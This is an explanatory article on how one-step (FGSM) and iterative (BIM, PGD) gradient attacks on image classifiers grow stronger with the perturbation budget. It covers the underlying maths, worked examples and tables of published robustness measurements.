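# How adversarial attack strength grows with the perturbation budget: one-step and iterative gradient attacks on classifiers and recommenders

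## What are a perturbation budget, a one-step attack and an iterative attack?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard example, an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into classes, correctly labels a photo as a panda, but labels it a gibbon after an attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to see. In a gradient attack, the attacker computes how the model's error changes with each pixel and shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the error. The damage depends largely on how far the pixels may move and how often the attacker recomputes the direction.

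NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces gradient-based attacks on neural networks to 2013, when Szegedy and co-authors and Biggio and co-authors found them independently. Szegedy's version needed a lot of computation to optimise the attack for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They wanted a quick way to train networks on attacked images. They also wanted to support their argument that networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear functions, in which case an attack designed for linear functions should break them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM drove a simple classifier to 99.9% error. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether attacked images still fool a network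 after being printed and photographed. One of their attacks repeated the FGSM step many times at a small size, and is called the basic iterative method (BIM, also I-FGSM). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the repeated steps from random points. They called this projected gradient descent (PGD) and used it both to test networks and to train them. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still treats PGD as a standard benchmark.

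### Loss and gradient

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each class. The loss J(x, y) measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label y. It is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single correct label reduces to J = −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

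Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ. The gradient contains one number for each pixel value, which measures how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The attacker should brighten the image where the number is positive and darken it where the number is negative. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, produces all of these numbers in one backward pass through the network.

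### The budget

Without a limit on the change, the task is trivial, since the attacker could replace the panda with a photo of a gibbon. The perturbation budget ε sets this limit by requiring the altered input x′ to satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, so x′ lies in a ball of radius ε around the original input x. The shape of the ball depends on the norm used to measure distance. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

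Suppose one attacker changes all four pixels of a four-pixel image by 3 brightness levels, and another changes a single pixel by 6. Both changes have an L2 length of 6, because √(4 × 3²) = √(6²), but their L∞ sizes are 3 and 6. An L2 budget of 6 therefore allows both, while an L∞ budget of 3 allows only the change that is spread out. An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, whereas under an L2 budget a larger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

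If each of an image's N values changes by ε, the L∞ size of the change is ε but its L2 length is ε√N, so the gap between the two measures grows with image size. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) scales its L2 budgets by √N for that reason. CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour pictures, has 3,072 values per image, so changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74.

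The 255 in a budget such as 8/255 comes from 8-bit images, which store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most software rescales these values to run from 0 to 1 before passing them to the network. One brightness level is then 1/255, and a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets every value change by up to eight levels. Papers report budgets on different scales. Kurakin and colleagues keep the 0 to 255 scale and write ε = 16 for what others call 16/255. Mądry and colleagues write ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 but ε = 0.3 on MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1. In the panda example, ε = 0.007 corresponds to one brightness level after the attacked network converts pixels to real numbers, but it would be nearly two levels on a 0 to 1 scale.

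Perturbation budgets also stop being meaningful above a certain size. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that at an L∞ budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey rectangle, so no classifier can do better than guess. Images can become unrecognisable at much smaller budgets, depending on the dataset. The paper puts this point at 0.2 for most CIFAR-10 images, while people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3.

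### One step

FGSM spends the whole budget at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function turns each nonzero gradient entry into +1 or −1, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. Software then clips any values outside the valid pixel range. Before clipping, this is the best possible move if the loss is linear in the input. A change δ would then raise the loss by the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ are the entries of the gradient. Since each pixel value can change by up to ε regardless of the others, the attacker maximises the sum by moving each one by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

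The same sum explains why invisible changes can have a large effect on the output. For a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that the attack shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 0.96. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

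Under an L2 budget, the step instead follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε: x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂.

For logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation within the L∞ ball. A deep network is only roughly linear, and only near x, so iterative attacks take more than one step.

### Many steps

BIM takes a small step of size α, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats:

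x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Clip returns each value to the interval from x − ε to x + ε, and to the valid pixel range. PGD has the same form but a different start:

x₀ = a random point in the ball,  xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Here Π is the projection, which replaces any point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ ball, the projection clips each value separately, so the two methods differ only in the random start. Carlini and colleagues call them nearly identical and see little use in running both as if they were independent tests.

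This example works through one PGD step with ε = 8 and α = 2 in brightness levels. Mądry and colleagues used these values, with seven steps, to train on CIFAR-10. Partway through the attack, three of the pixels are as follows.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 100 | 150 | 252 |
| Current value | 107 | 145 | 254 |
| Gradient | +0.03 | −0.20 | +0.001 |
| Sign | +1 | −1 | +1 |
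| After the move | 109 | 143 | 256 |
| After projection | 108 | 143 | 255 |

Pixel A overshoots its limit of 108 and is set back to 108. Pixel B is still within its interval of 142 to 158, so it stays at 143. Pixel C has budget left but stops at 255, the maximum brightness. The step is as large for pixel C as for pixel B, although pixel C's gradient is 200 times smaller, because the sign discards magnitudes. The next step uses a new gradient computed at (108, 143, 255), and any pixel whose gradient entry has changed sign reverses direction. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step.

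Papers do not always distinguish PGD from BIM. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) calls its attack "PGD", but the attack starts from the clean input and takes ten steps of ε/10, which makes it BIM in the sense used here. The steps add up to exactly ε, so the perturbation never has to be clipped to stay within the budget.

The computation an attack needs is easiest to measure in gradients, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. FGSM needs one gradient at any budget. An iterative attack with T steps needs T, or T × R if the attacker runs it from R random starts and keeps the worst result for each image. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) compares FGSM with ten-step PGD, which needs ten times as many gradients. The robustness test in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses 20 steps and three restarts, or 60 gradients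 per image. The number of gradients in an iterative attack may also depend on the budget. Kurakin and colleagues moved pixels by one level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 gradients at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16.

### Aims and access

The rules above are for untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class y* and lowers the loss for that class, so y* replaces y and the plus sign before the step becomes a minus. Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks because ImageNet, a large photo collection, has many classes that differ only slightly, and an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. They targeted the class that the network rated least likely, which produces mistakes such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane. A targeted attack is harder in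 principle, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one.

Attacks differ too in what the attacker can see. A white-box attack uses the gradients of the very model it is meant to fool. NIST defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and gives the main reason for studying such a well-informed attacker: to test a system against the worst case. In a transfer attack the attacker computes the perturbation on another model, the surrogate, and then tries the finished image on the target. This works surprisingly often, though usually less well. Against one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, seven-step PGD left 50.0% of images correctly classified when it used the network's own gradients, and 64.2% when it used those of a separately trained copy. (Other attackers send the target many queries and learn from its answers, without any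 gradients.)

### Success rate, robust accuracy and their curves

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The success rate views the matter from the attacker's side, but it is not simply the remainder. In the definition of Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, an untargeted attack gets credit only for inputs that the model had right beforehand:

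success rate = (inputs right before and wrong after) / (inputs right before)

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and 36 of those are still classified correctly after the attack. If the other ten stay wrong, robust accuracy is 36%, but the attack's success rate is 54/90, or 60%. For a targeted attack, the success rate is the share of all inputs that end up in the chosen class. In the momentum paper, Dong and colleagues avoid this mismatch by attacking only images that all their models classify correctly, so untargeted success and robust accuracy add up to 100%.

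Each number holds for only one budget, so getting a curve requires repeating the attack at a series of budgets. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the programming library PyTorch, does this with FGSM on a small MNIST network. The success rates below are calculated from the tutorial's counts.

| Budget ε (pixels from 0 to 1) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
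|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 98.7 | 96.3 | 90.6 | 77.9 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 16.5 |
| Success rate (%) | 0 | 2.5 | 8.2 | 21.1 | 43.5 | 67.0 | 83.2 |

Raising the budget from 0 to 0.05 lowers the network's accuracy by 2.4 points, while raising it from 0.20 to 0.25 lowers it by 23. Someone who tested only at 0.05 would therefore think the network robust. In their benchmark of 15 attacks against 16 models, Dong and colleagues also found that which of two defences looks stronger can depend on the budget.

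A larger ball contains every smaller one, so if an attack always found the worst point in the ball, robust accuracy could never rise with ε. Real attacks are not guaranteed to find that point, so Carlini and colleagues treat a success rate that falls as the budget grows as a sign of a flawed attack. For the same reason, measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value, since a better search of the same ball may find errors that the first search missed. For example, *SORA* (2026) reports results for a network trained on images produced by ten-step PGD. At 3/255, the network classifies 70.9% of images correctly under FGSM and 70.5% under PGD. The figures are 50.9% and 45.9% at 9/255, and 31.5% and 17.0% at 17/255, where PGD leaves little more than half as many images correctly classified as FGSM does.

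## Why does one step fall behind many as the budget grows?

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean input, and uses it for the whole step to the edge of the ball. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as designed to be fast rather than optimal. How much this weakens the attack depends on how much the gradient changes along the way, and if the gradient stays the same, extra steps gain nothing.

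### When the loss is linear

If the loss is linear in the input, no change within an L∞ budget raises it more than FGSM's does, because FGSM moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. With gradient g, the gain is

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

Here ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For three pixel values with gradient entries 0.03, −0.20 and 0.001, the L1 norm is 0.231, so a one-step attack with a budget of 8 brightness levels raises the loss by about 1.85. PGD searches the same ball, so it can at best match that increase. Under an L2 budget, the largest possible gain is ε‖g‖₂, and a single step along the gradient reaches it.

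On a linear loss, PGD matches FGSM if its steps are long enough in total. The gradient has the same signs everywhere, so each coordinate moves in one direction until it reaches its limit. A coordinate that starts at the clean input has to move ε, but one that starts at a random point may have to move as far as 2ε, from one limit to the other. For this reason, *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses 40 steps of ε/40 without a random start and 40 steps of 2ε/40 with one. With 40 steps of ε/40 from a random start, PGD would do worse than FGSM.

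Logistic regression with labels y = ±1 has the loss log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), which is not linear in x. But the loss increases with −y(w·x + b), which is linear, so the FGSM perturbation still maximizes it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. No other attack within the ball could produce a higher error on those images.

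This proof does not apply to softmax regression, which has a separate weight vector for each of several classes. Its gradient combines the weight vectors in proportions that depend on the predicted probabilities, which change as the input moves.

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) ran both attacks on models that predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacks could change six numeric fields, such as age and weekly working hours, with ε measured in standard deviations. PGD took ten steps of 2ε/10 from a random start. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random high earner above a random low earner. All figures are averages over three training runs without any defence.

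| Budget ε | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, FGSM | 0.9040 | 0.8643 | 0.8156 | 0.7580 |
| Logistic regression, PGD | 0.9040 | 0.8643 | 0.8156 | 0.7580 |
| Small neural network, FGSM | 0.9111 | 0.8645 | 0.8046 | 0.7321 |
| Small neural network, PGD | 0.9111 | 0.8645 | 0.8044 | 0.7314 |

For logistic regression, the two attacks' success rates also match, at 3.68%, 8.56% and 14.33%. The proof implies that they must, so this mainly confirms that both attacks work as they should.

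The neural network has one hidden layer, which makes its loss nonlinear, and a tiny gap between FGSM and PGD appears at a budget of 0.2 and widens at 0.3. At 0.3 the success rates are 18.58% for FGSM and 18.64% for PGD, and the AUC gap is smaller than the variation between training runs. The gap is probably this small partly because a ball in six dimensions has only 64 corners, so PGD has few alternatives to the corner that FGSM picks. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the ball has 2^3072 corners.

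### What curvature does

For a curved loss, the next term of the Taylor expansion shows how far the linear estimate is off. Write p for sign(g), the direction in which FGSM moves, and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each gradient entry changes as each input value changes. Then

J(x + εp) − J(x) ≈ ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² pᵀHp

The first term is the gain that a linear loss would give. The second is the error of that estimate, and pᵀHp measures the curvature in FGSM's direction. Doubling the budget doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so the first term dominates at small budgets. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the loss FGSM reaches differs from the maximum loss in the ball by order ε². How small the budget must be for this bound to be useful depends on the curvature.

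*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound that covers losses that are not quadratic. It defines γ(ε, x) as the linear estimate's largest error anywhere in the ball. No attack can raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖₁ + γ, and FGSM raises it by at least ε‖g‖₁ − γ, so FGSM falls at most 2γ short of the best possible attack. If the gradient is constant throughout the ball, γ is zero and FGSM is optimal. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) also states this condition.

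The sign of the curvature matters too. If pᵀHp is positive, the loss rises faster than the linear estimate. If it is negative, the slope in FGSM's direction flattens out and eventually turns downward. For this second case, *SORA* derives the best length for a single step:

α* = ‖g‖₁ / (−pᵀHp)

In the quadratic approximation, FGSM's gain shrinks once ε passes α*, and past 2α* the attack lowers the loss below its clean-input value. The full Hessian of an image network would take far too much computation, but a second gradient is enough to estimate α*. If g′ is the gradient after a trial step of length α, then α* = α / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁).

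Curvature also changes which way each pixel should move. After a perturbation δ, the gradient is roughly g + Hδ, so a pixel's gradient changes sign when its Hδ term is opposite in sign to its g term and larger in size. Larger perturbations reverse more signs. An iterative attack adjusts to these reversals at its next step, whereas FGSM keeps the signs it computed at the start.

The loss of an ordinary image classifier is curved enough for one-step attacks to fall behind iterative ones. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) finds that 20-step PGD is much more effective than FGSM on these classifiers, and that the gap is smaller on adversarially trained networks, whose loss is flatter. In the momentum paper, Dong and colleagues attacked four ordinarily trained ImageNet networks with white-box access. FGSM fooled the networks on 55% to 73% of images, and BIM on 99%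 to 100%.

### An example with two coordinates

Let a and b be the changes to two pixel values, in brightness levels, and suppose they change the loss by

a + b − b²/8

The loss is linear in a and curved in b. Its gradient is (1, 1 − b/4), which equals (1, 1) at the clean input. FGSM therefore raises both a and b by ε, which increases the loss by 2ε − ε²/8.

An ideal iterative attack, which takes very small steps, also starts by raising both a and b. When b reaches 4, the gradient with respect to b is zero and any further increase would lower the loss, so the attack leaves b at 4 and keeps raising a. Its gain equals FGSM's up to ε = 4 and is ε + 2 for larger ε.

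| Budget ε | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate, 2ε | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Error of the estimate, ε²/8 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 32 |
| FGSM's gain | 3.5 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Iterative attack's gain | 3.5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Iterative attack's endpoint (a, b) | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (8, 4) | (12, 4) | (16, 4) |

At ε = 4, the linear estimate is a third too high, but FGSM still finds the best point in the ball because it needs only the signs of the gradient, which stay correct until b passes 4. Between ε = 4 and ε = 8, FGSM still gains from extra budget, but less than the iterative attack does. At ε = 12, it gains no more than it did at ε = 4.

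With ‖g‖₁ = 2 and pᵀHp = −1/4, the formula for the best single step gives α* = 8, which is where FGSM's gain peaks. An attacker who knew this could stop at 8 and keep a gain of 8 at every larger budget. That would avoid the decline, but the iterative attack would still do better, with a gain of 14 at ε = 12. The best value of a is always the limit and the best value of b is 4, so a single step that moves both by the same amount can't reach both values.

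Success rate counts changed labels, so it depends on how much the loss must rise before a label changes. If a rise of 7 is enough, the iterative attack succeeds at every budget from 5 upward, while FGSM succeeds only at budgets between about 5.2 and 10.8. If the label changes only after a rise of 9, the iterative attack needs a budget of 7 and FGSM fails at every budget. Over a test set where the required rise varies widely between inputs, FGSM's success rate would level off and then fall as the budget grows, while the iterative attack's would keep rising.

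The iterative attack is stronger here because it can leave b inside its interval, which FGSM can't do. On real images, being able to stop inside the interval may matter less than the choice of corner. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained some CIFAR-10 networks on PGD images with a budget of 8/255, and others on PGD images moved to a corner by pushing every pixel change to plus or minus the full budget. The two sets were about equally robust, at 50.5% and 50.6%, while networks trained on FGSM images ended at 0%. This evidence is indirect because it comes from training, not from comparing attacks on one fixed model, but it suggests that PGD's advantage lies mostly in finding a better corner.

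### The true worst case never weakens

The highest loss anywhere in the ball never falls as the budget grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. The loss that FGSM reaches can fall, because FGSM tries only one point at each budget. In the example, the point (8, 8) is still available at ε = 12 and gains 8, but FGSM tries only (12, 12) and gains 6. *SORA* reports this effect in a network trained on FGSM images, which classifies more images correctly under FGSM at 6/255 than at 2/255.

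Iterative attacks can also weaken as the budget grows, though less often. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026) attacked a small simulated quantum classifier that detects false data in power-grid measurements. They ran ten iterative steps from the clean input, separately at each of several budgets. In 5 of 40 cases, the loss fell at least once as the budget grew. For their reported results, they prevented this by keeping the strongest perturbation from smaller budgets as a candidate at larger ones. The same precaution would keep FGSM's gain in the example at 8 from ε = 8 onward.

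### Why PGD can still miss the worst case

The ideal attack in the example always finds the best point, but real attacks take a limited number of fixed-size steps, and real losses have many peaks. Finding the exact worst case for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. PGD is a practical substitute that can miss the worst case in several ways.

A one-step attack may fall behind because some images take more than one step to push into the wrong class. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* tracked when images were first misclassified during a 20-step attack at a budget of 0.1. On an ordinarily trained network, most were misclassified at the first step. On a network trained against attacks of that size, the misclassifications were spread over many steps, so a shorter run would miss some of them. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient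 Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defended networks with up to 1,000 steps. Successful attacks typically needed only two or three, but the researchers note that some images can take thousands.

More steps don't help once the attack has entered a cycle. In the two-coordinate example with ε = 12 and steps of 3, starting from the clean input, b rises from 0 to 6 and then alternates between 3 and 6, because the gradient for b is negative at 6 and positive at 3. The value a rises to its limit of 12 and stays there. The attack then alternates between (12, 3) and (12, 6), with gains of 13.875 and 13.5, and never reaches the gain of 14 available at (12, 4). If changing the label requires a gain of at least 13.9, no number of these steps will change it.

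Doldo and colleagues often found such cycles, always on the boundary of the ball. In one run on a CIFAR-10 network, the attack began alternating between two points after 845 steps. Once an attack with a fixed step size returns to an earlier point, it computes the same gradient and repeats the same moves, so they can stop it there without weakening it.

A bad starting point can also lead PGD to a lower maximum. Suppose changing one pixel by u changes the loss by u + u²/4, and the budget is 8. The loss rises by 24 at u = 8 but by 8 at u = −8. The gradient, 1 + u/2, is negative below −2, so a run that starts there moves toward −8. A uniformly random start falls in that region 37.5% of the time, and three independent starts all do so about 5% of the time. FGSM starts from zero and reaches u = 8 in one step, so a single PGD run can do worse than FGSM. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based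 Adversarial Testing* (2019) recommends more restarts for models that behave less linearly.

Finally, a model can still be right at the point with the highest loss. With three classes, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.34 and the others 0.33 each is right, with a cross-entropy loss of 1.08. If it gives the correct class 0.45 and one other class 0.55, it is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first point. Qin and colleagues instead maximised the score of a wrong class minus that of the correct class, because they found that this left fewer images correctly classified.

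Doldo and colleagues checked how much PGD misses by comparing their results with RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks tested with a stronger combination of attacks. The robust accuracy they measured with PGD was within 1% of the leaderboard's for four of the five ImageNet networks, within 3% for CIFAR-10 and within 7% for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. PGD may miss more than these gaps show, since the combined attacks can miss errors too.

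## What do measurements on image classifiers show, and where do the gains stop?

Iterative attacks fool undefended image networks on almost every picture, using changes that people barely notice. One-step attacks fail on many pictures, and a larger budget often doesn't help. In an early test, published in the 2017 momentum paper, Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, at budgets from 1 to 40 brightness levels. BIM, an iterative attack, moved each pixel by one level per step, so it took more steps at larger budgets. As the budget grew, it soon fooled the network on all 1,000 test images. The success rate of FGSM, a one-step attack, fell at large budgets. The researchers attributed this to decision boundaries that are not straight over such distances.

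At a budget of 16, they compared four networks, with ten steps for BIM. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 61.0 | 55.3 | 72.9 |
| BIM | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 98.6 |

FGSM's success rate varies by almost 18 percentage points between networks, while BIM's varies by 1.4. BIM fools Inception-ResNet v2 on 99.6% of images, so testing only with FGSM could give the false impression that this network is fairly robust.

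The gap looks larger still when measured by the budget each attack needs for the same result. Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, tuned several attacks on MobileNetV2, a small ImageNet network, until nearly every label changed. They gave FGSM an L∞ budget of 0.5 and an L2 budget of 100, and PGD budgets of 0.03 and 5. The one-step attack therefore had 17 to 20 times the budget of the iterative one. The ratio is rough because they were looking for workable settings, not the smallest ones.

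### Accuracy at four budgets

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured the accuracy of undefended Inception v3 networks under attack at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Two of their attacks push the image towards the class the network rates least likely. The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly, so any wrong label counts as a success for the attack, even if it is not the target class. The FGSM row comes from a network at an earlier stage of training.

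| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| One step towards least likely class | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| BIM | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| BIM towards least likely class | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Most of the accuracy loss occurs by ε = 2. FGSM lowers the network's accuracy by 36 points at that budget, and by only four more at ε = 16. Ordinary BIM also gains little beyond ε = 2. Only the targeted iterative attack keeps getting stronger, until accuracy is almost zero.

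By this measure, BIM seems hardly better than a single step towards the least likely class. The gap is larger in top-5 accuracy, which counts the network as right if the correct class is among its five best guesses. At ε = 16, top-5 accuracy is 57.2% under the one-step attack and 28.8% under BIM. Of the images misclassified under the one-step attack, about 39% still have the correct class in the top five, compared with about 4% of those misclassified under BIM. The one-step attack often leaves the correct class ranked near the top, while BIM usually pushes it much lower.

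In their earlier paper on printed images, Kurakin and colleagues tested budgets up to 128 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved Inception v3's accuracy at the smallest budgets, changed little up to 32, and then slowly reduced accuracy to almost zero. The late gain has little to do with the gradient, because perturbations that large make the images unrecognisable even to people. BIM was stronger than FGSM up to a budget of about 48, but it stopped improving as the budget grew.

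### Three reasons for a flat curve

An attack's success rate can level off because the attack has fooled every image, because a single step overshoots, or because an iterative attack gets stuck. These plateaus may look the same on a plot, but only the first means that no errors are left to find.

An attack reaches the ceiling when the network misclassifies every image it had classified correctly before the attack. BIM reached it in Dong and colleagues' sweep, and a one-step attack can too if the model is simple enough. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) ran FGSM on a ten-class logistic regression for MNIST digits. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 0.4% at ε = 0.1, and to zero at ε = 0.5. At the ceiling, all attacks have the same success rate on all networks, so comparing them requires smaller budgets.

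A one-step attack can peak early because it overshoots. In the table above, accuracy under one step towards the least likely class rises from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. The network therefore misclassified at least 1,150 of the 50,000 test images at ε = 8 that it classified correctly at ε = 16. For these images, as in the two-coordinate example, the larger step went past points that cause misclassification and are still within the budget.

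An iterative attack can also stall before it reaches the maximum error rate. Ordinary BIM leaves 25.9% of images correctly classified at ε = 16, whereas targeted BIM leaves only 5.5% at ε = 4. So for at least a fifth of the test images, ordinary BIM failed even though a perturbation a quarter of the permitted size would have worked. Kurakin and colleagues found the same pattern on four networks at ε = 16, where ordinary BIM produced error rates of 73% to 79% and targeted BIM produced 99% to 100%.

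It is unclear why BIM stalled there. The accuracies in the table imply a success rate of about 67%, but Dong and colleagues ran nearly the same attack on the same architecture and fooled it on every image. BIM therefore does not always stall on Inception v3.

In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders*, Mandal (2023) also attacked VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes in the same format. The table shows accuracy in per cent before any defence.

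| Budget ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 99.0 | – | 91.0 | – | 82.4 | 72.7 |
| MNIST, PGD | 99.2 | 61.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 91.2 | – | 47.5 | – | 38.0 | 29.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 92.1 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 29.3 |

On MNIST, PGD makes the classifier mislabel nearly all digits at a perturbation budget of 0.3, while FGSM still leaves almost three quarters correctly classified. On Fashion-MNIST, most of the accuracy loss under PGD occurs by a budget of 0.05, and accuracy then levels off at 29%. FGSM matches PGD at 0.3 and lowers accuracy further, to 23.8% at 0.4 and 4.4% at 1.0.

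PGD probably stalled on some clothing pictures, so its results do not show that 29% of the pictures are robust at 0.3. If PGD had found every error, only 0.3% of the pictures would have their smallest fooling change between 0.10 and 0.30, but at least 5.6% would have it between 0.30 and 0.40, where FGSM succeeds. That jump is hard to believe. Zero gradients at the clean pictures can explain only a small part of the stalling, because FGSM leaves a picture with a zero gradient unchanged at any budget, yet at ε = 1.5 it left only 4.1% of pictures correctly classified. This argument assumes that the networks in the FGSM and PGD runs were at least very similar, since their clean accuracies differ slightly. Mandal does not report the number or size of PGD's steps, which might show whether it stalled.

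### Does error grow as a power of the budget?

For the part of the curve before it flattens, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, propose a general rule. They define the adversarial error E as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, and find that at small budgets it follows a power law:

E ≈ A · ε^B

The constant A differs from network to network, but the exponent B was between 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM, its L2 version and PGD, so doubling the budget multiplies the error by about 1.9 to 2.5. Exponents were similar on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in linear models as well as deep networks, and even in a network that had memorised randomly shuffled labels. The one-step attack towards the least likely class was the exception, with exponents from 1.8 to 2.5.

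Cubuk and colleagues base their explanation on the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. An attack succeeds when it closes the gap between the highest logit and another one. In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks at budgets below 50, the class with the second-highest logit overtook the top class. For a small ε, the attack narrows the gap between these two by roughly ε times a rate k, which they replace with its average over the data. Under this approximation, the error is the share of images whose gap is smaller than kε.

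Suppose the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and each brightness level added to the budget narrows them by 2. A budget of 0.2 then fools the network on the 4% of images with a gap below 0.4, and a budget of 0.4 fools it on 8%. The growth is linear because small gaps are as common as large ones. Cubuk and colleagues show that gaps near zero are spread evenly if the logits are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. Real logits are not independent, but the gaps the team measured in trained networks had nearly the same distribution near zero.

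The law holds only over a very short range. On ImageNet, that range ends at ε = 0.2, a fifth of a brightness level, which is too small a change for an 8-bit image file to store. Networks already lose 10 to 25 points of accuracy by then. On CIFAR-10, the fitted exponent is 0.99 up to ε = 1. Linear growth couldn't last much longer, because an ImageNet network that starts at 78% accuracy and loses 10 points at ε = 0.2 would reach zero at about ε = 1.6.

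Other measurements cover larger perturbation budgets. Any two points on a curve give an exponent, log(E₂/E₁) / log(ε₂/ε₁). The table lists this exponent for FGSM results, including those from Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Model and data | From ε | To ε | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST (Korotkova and Katrutsa) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
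| Small convolutional network, MNIST (Inkawhich) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| VGG-16, MNIST (Mandal) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
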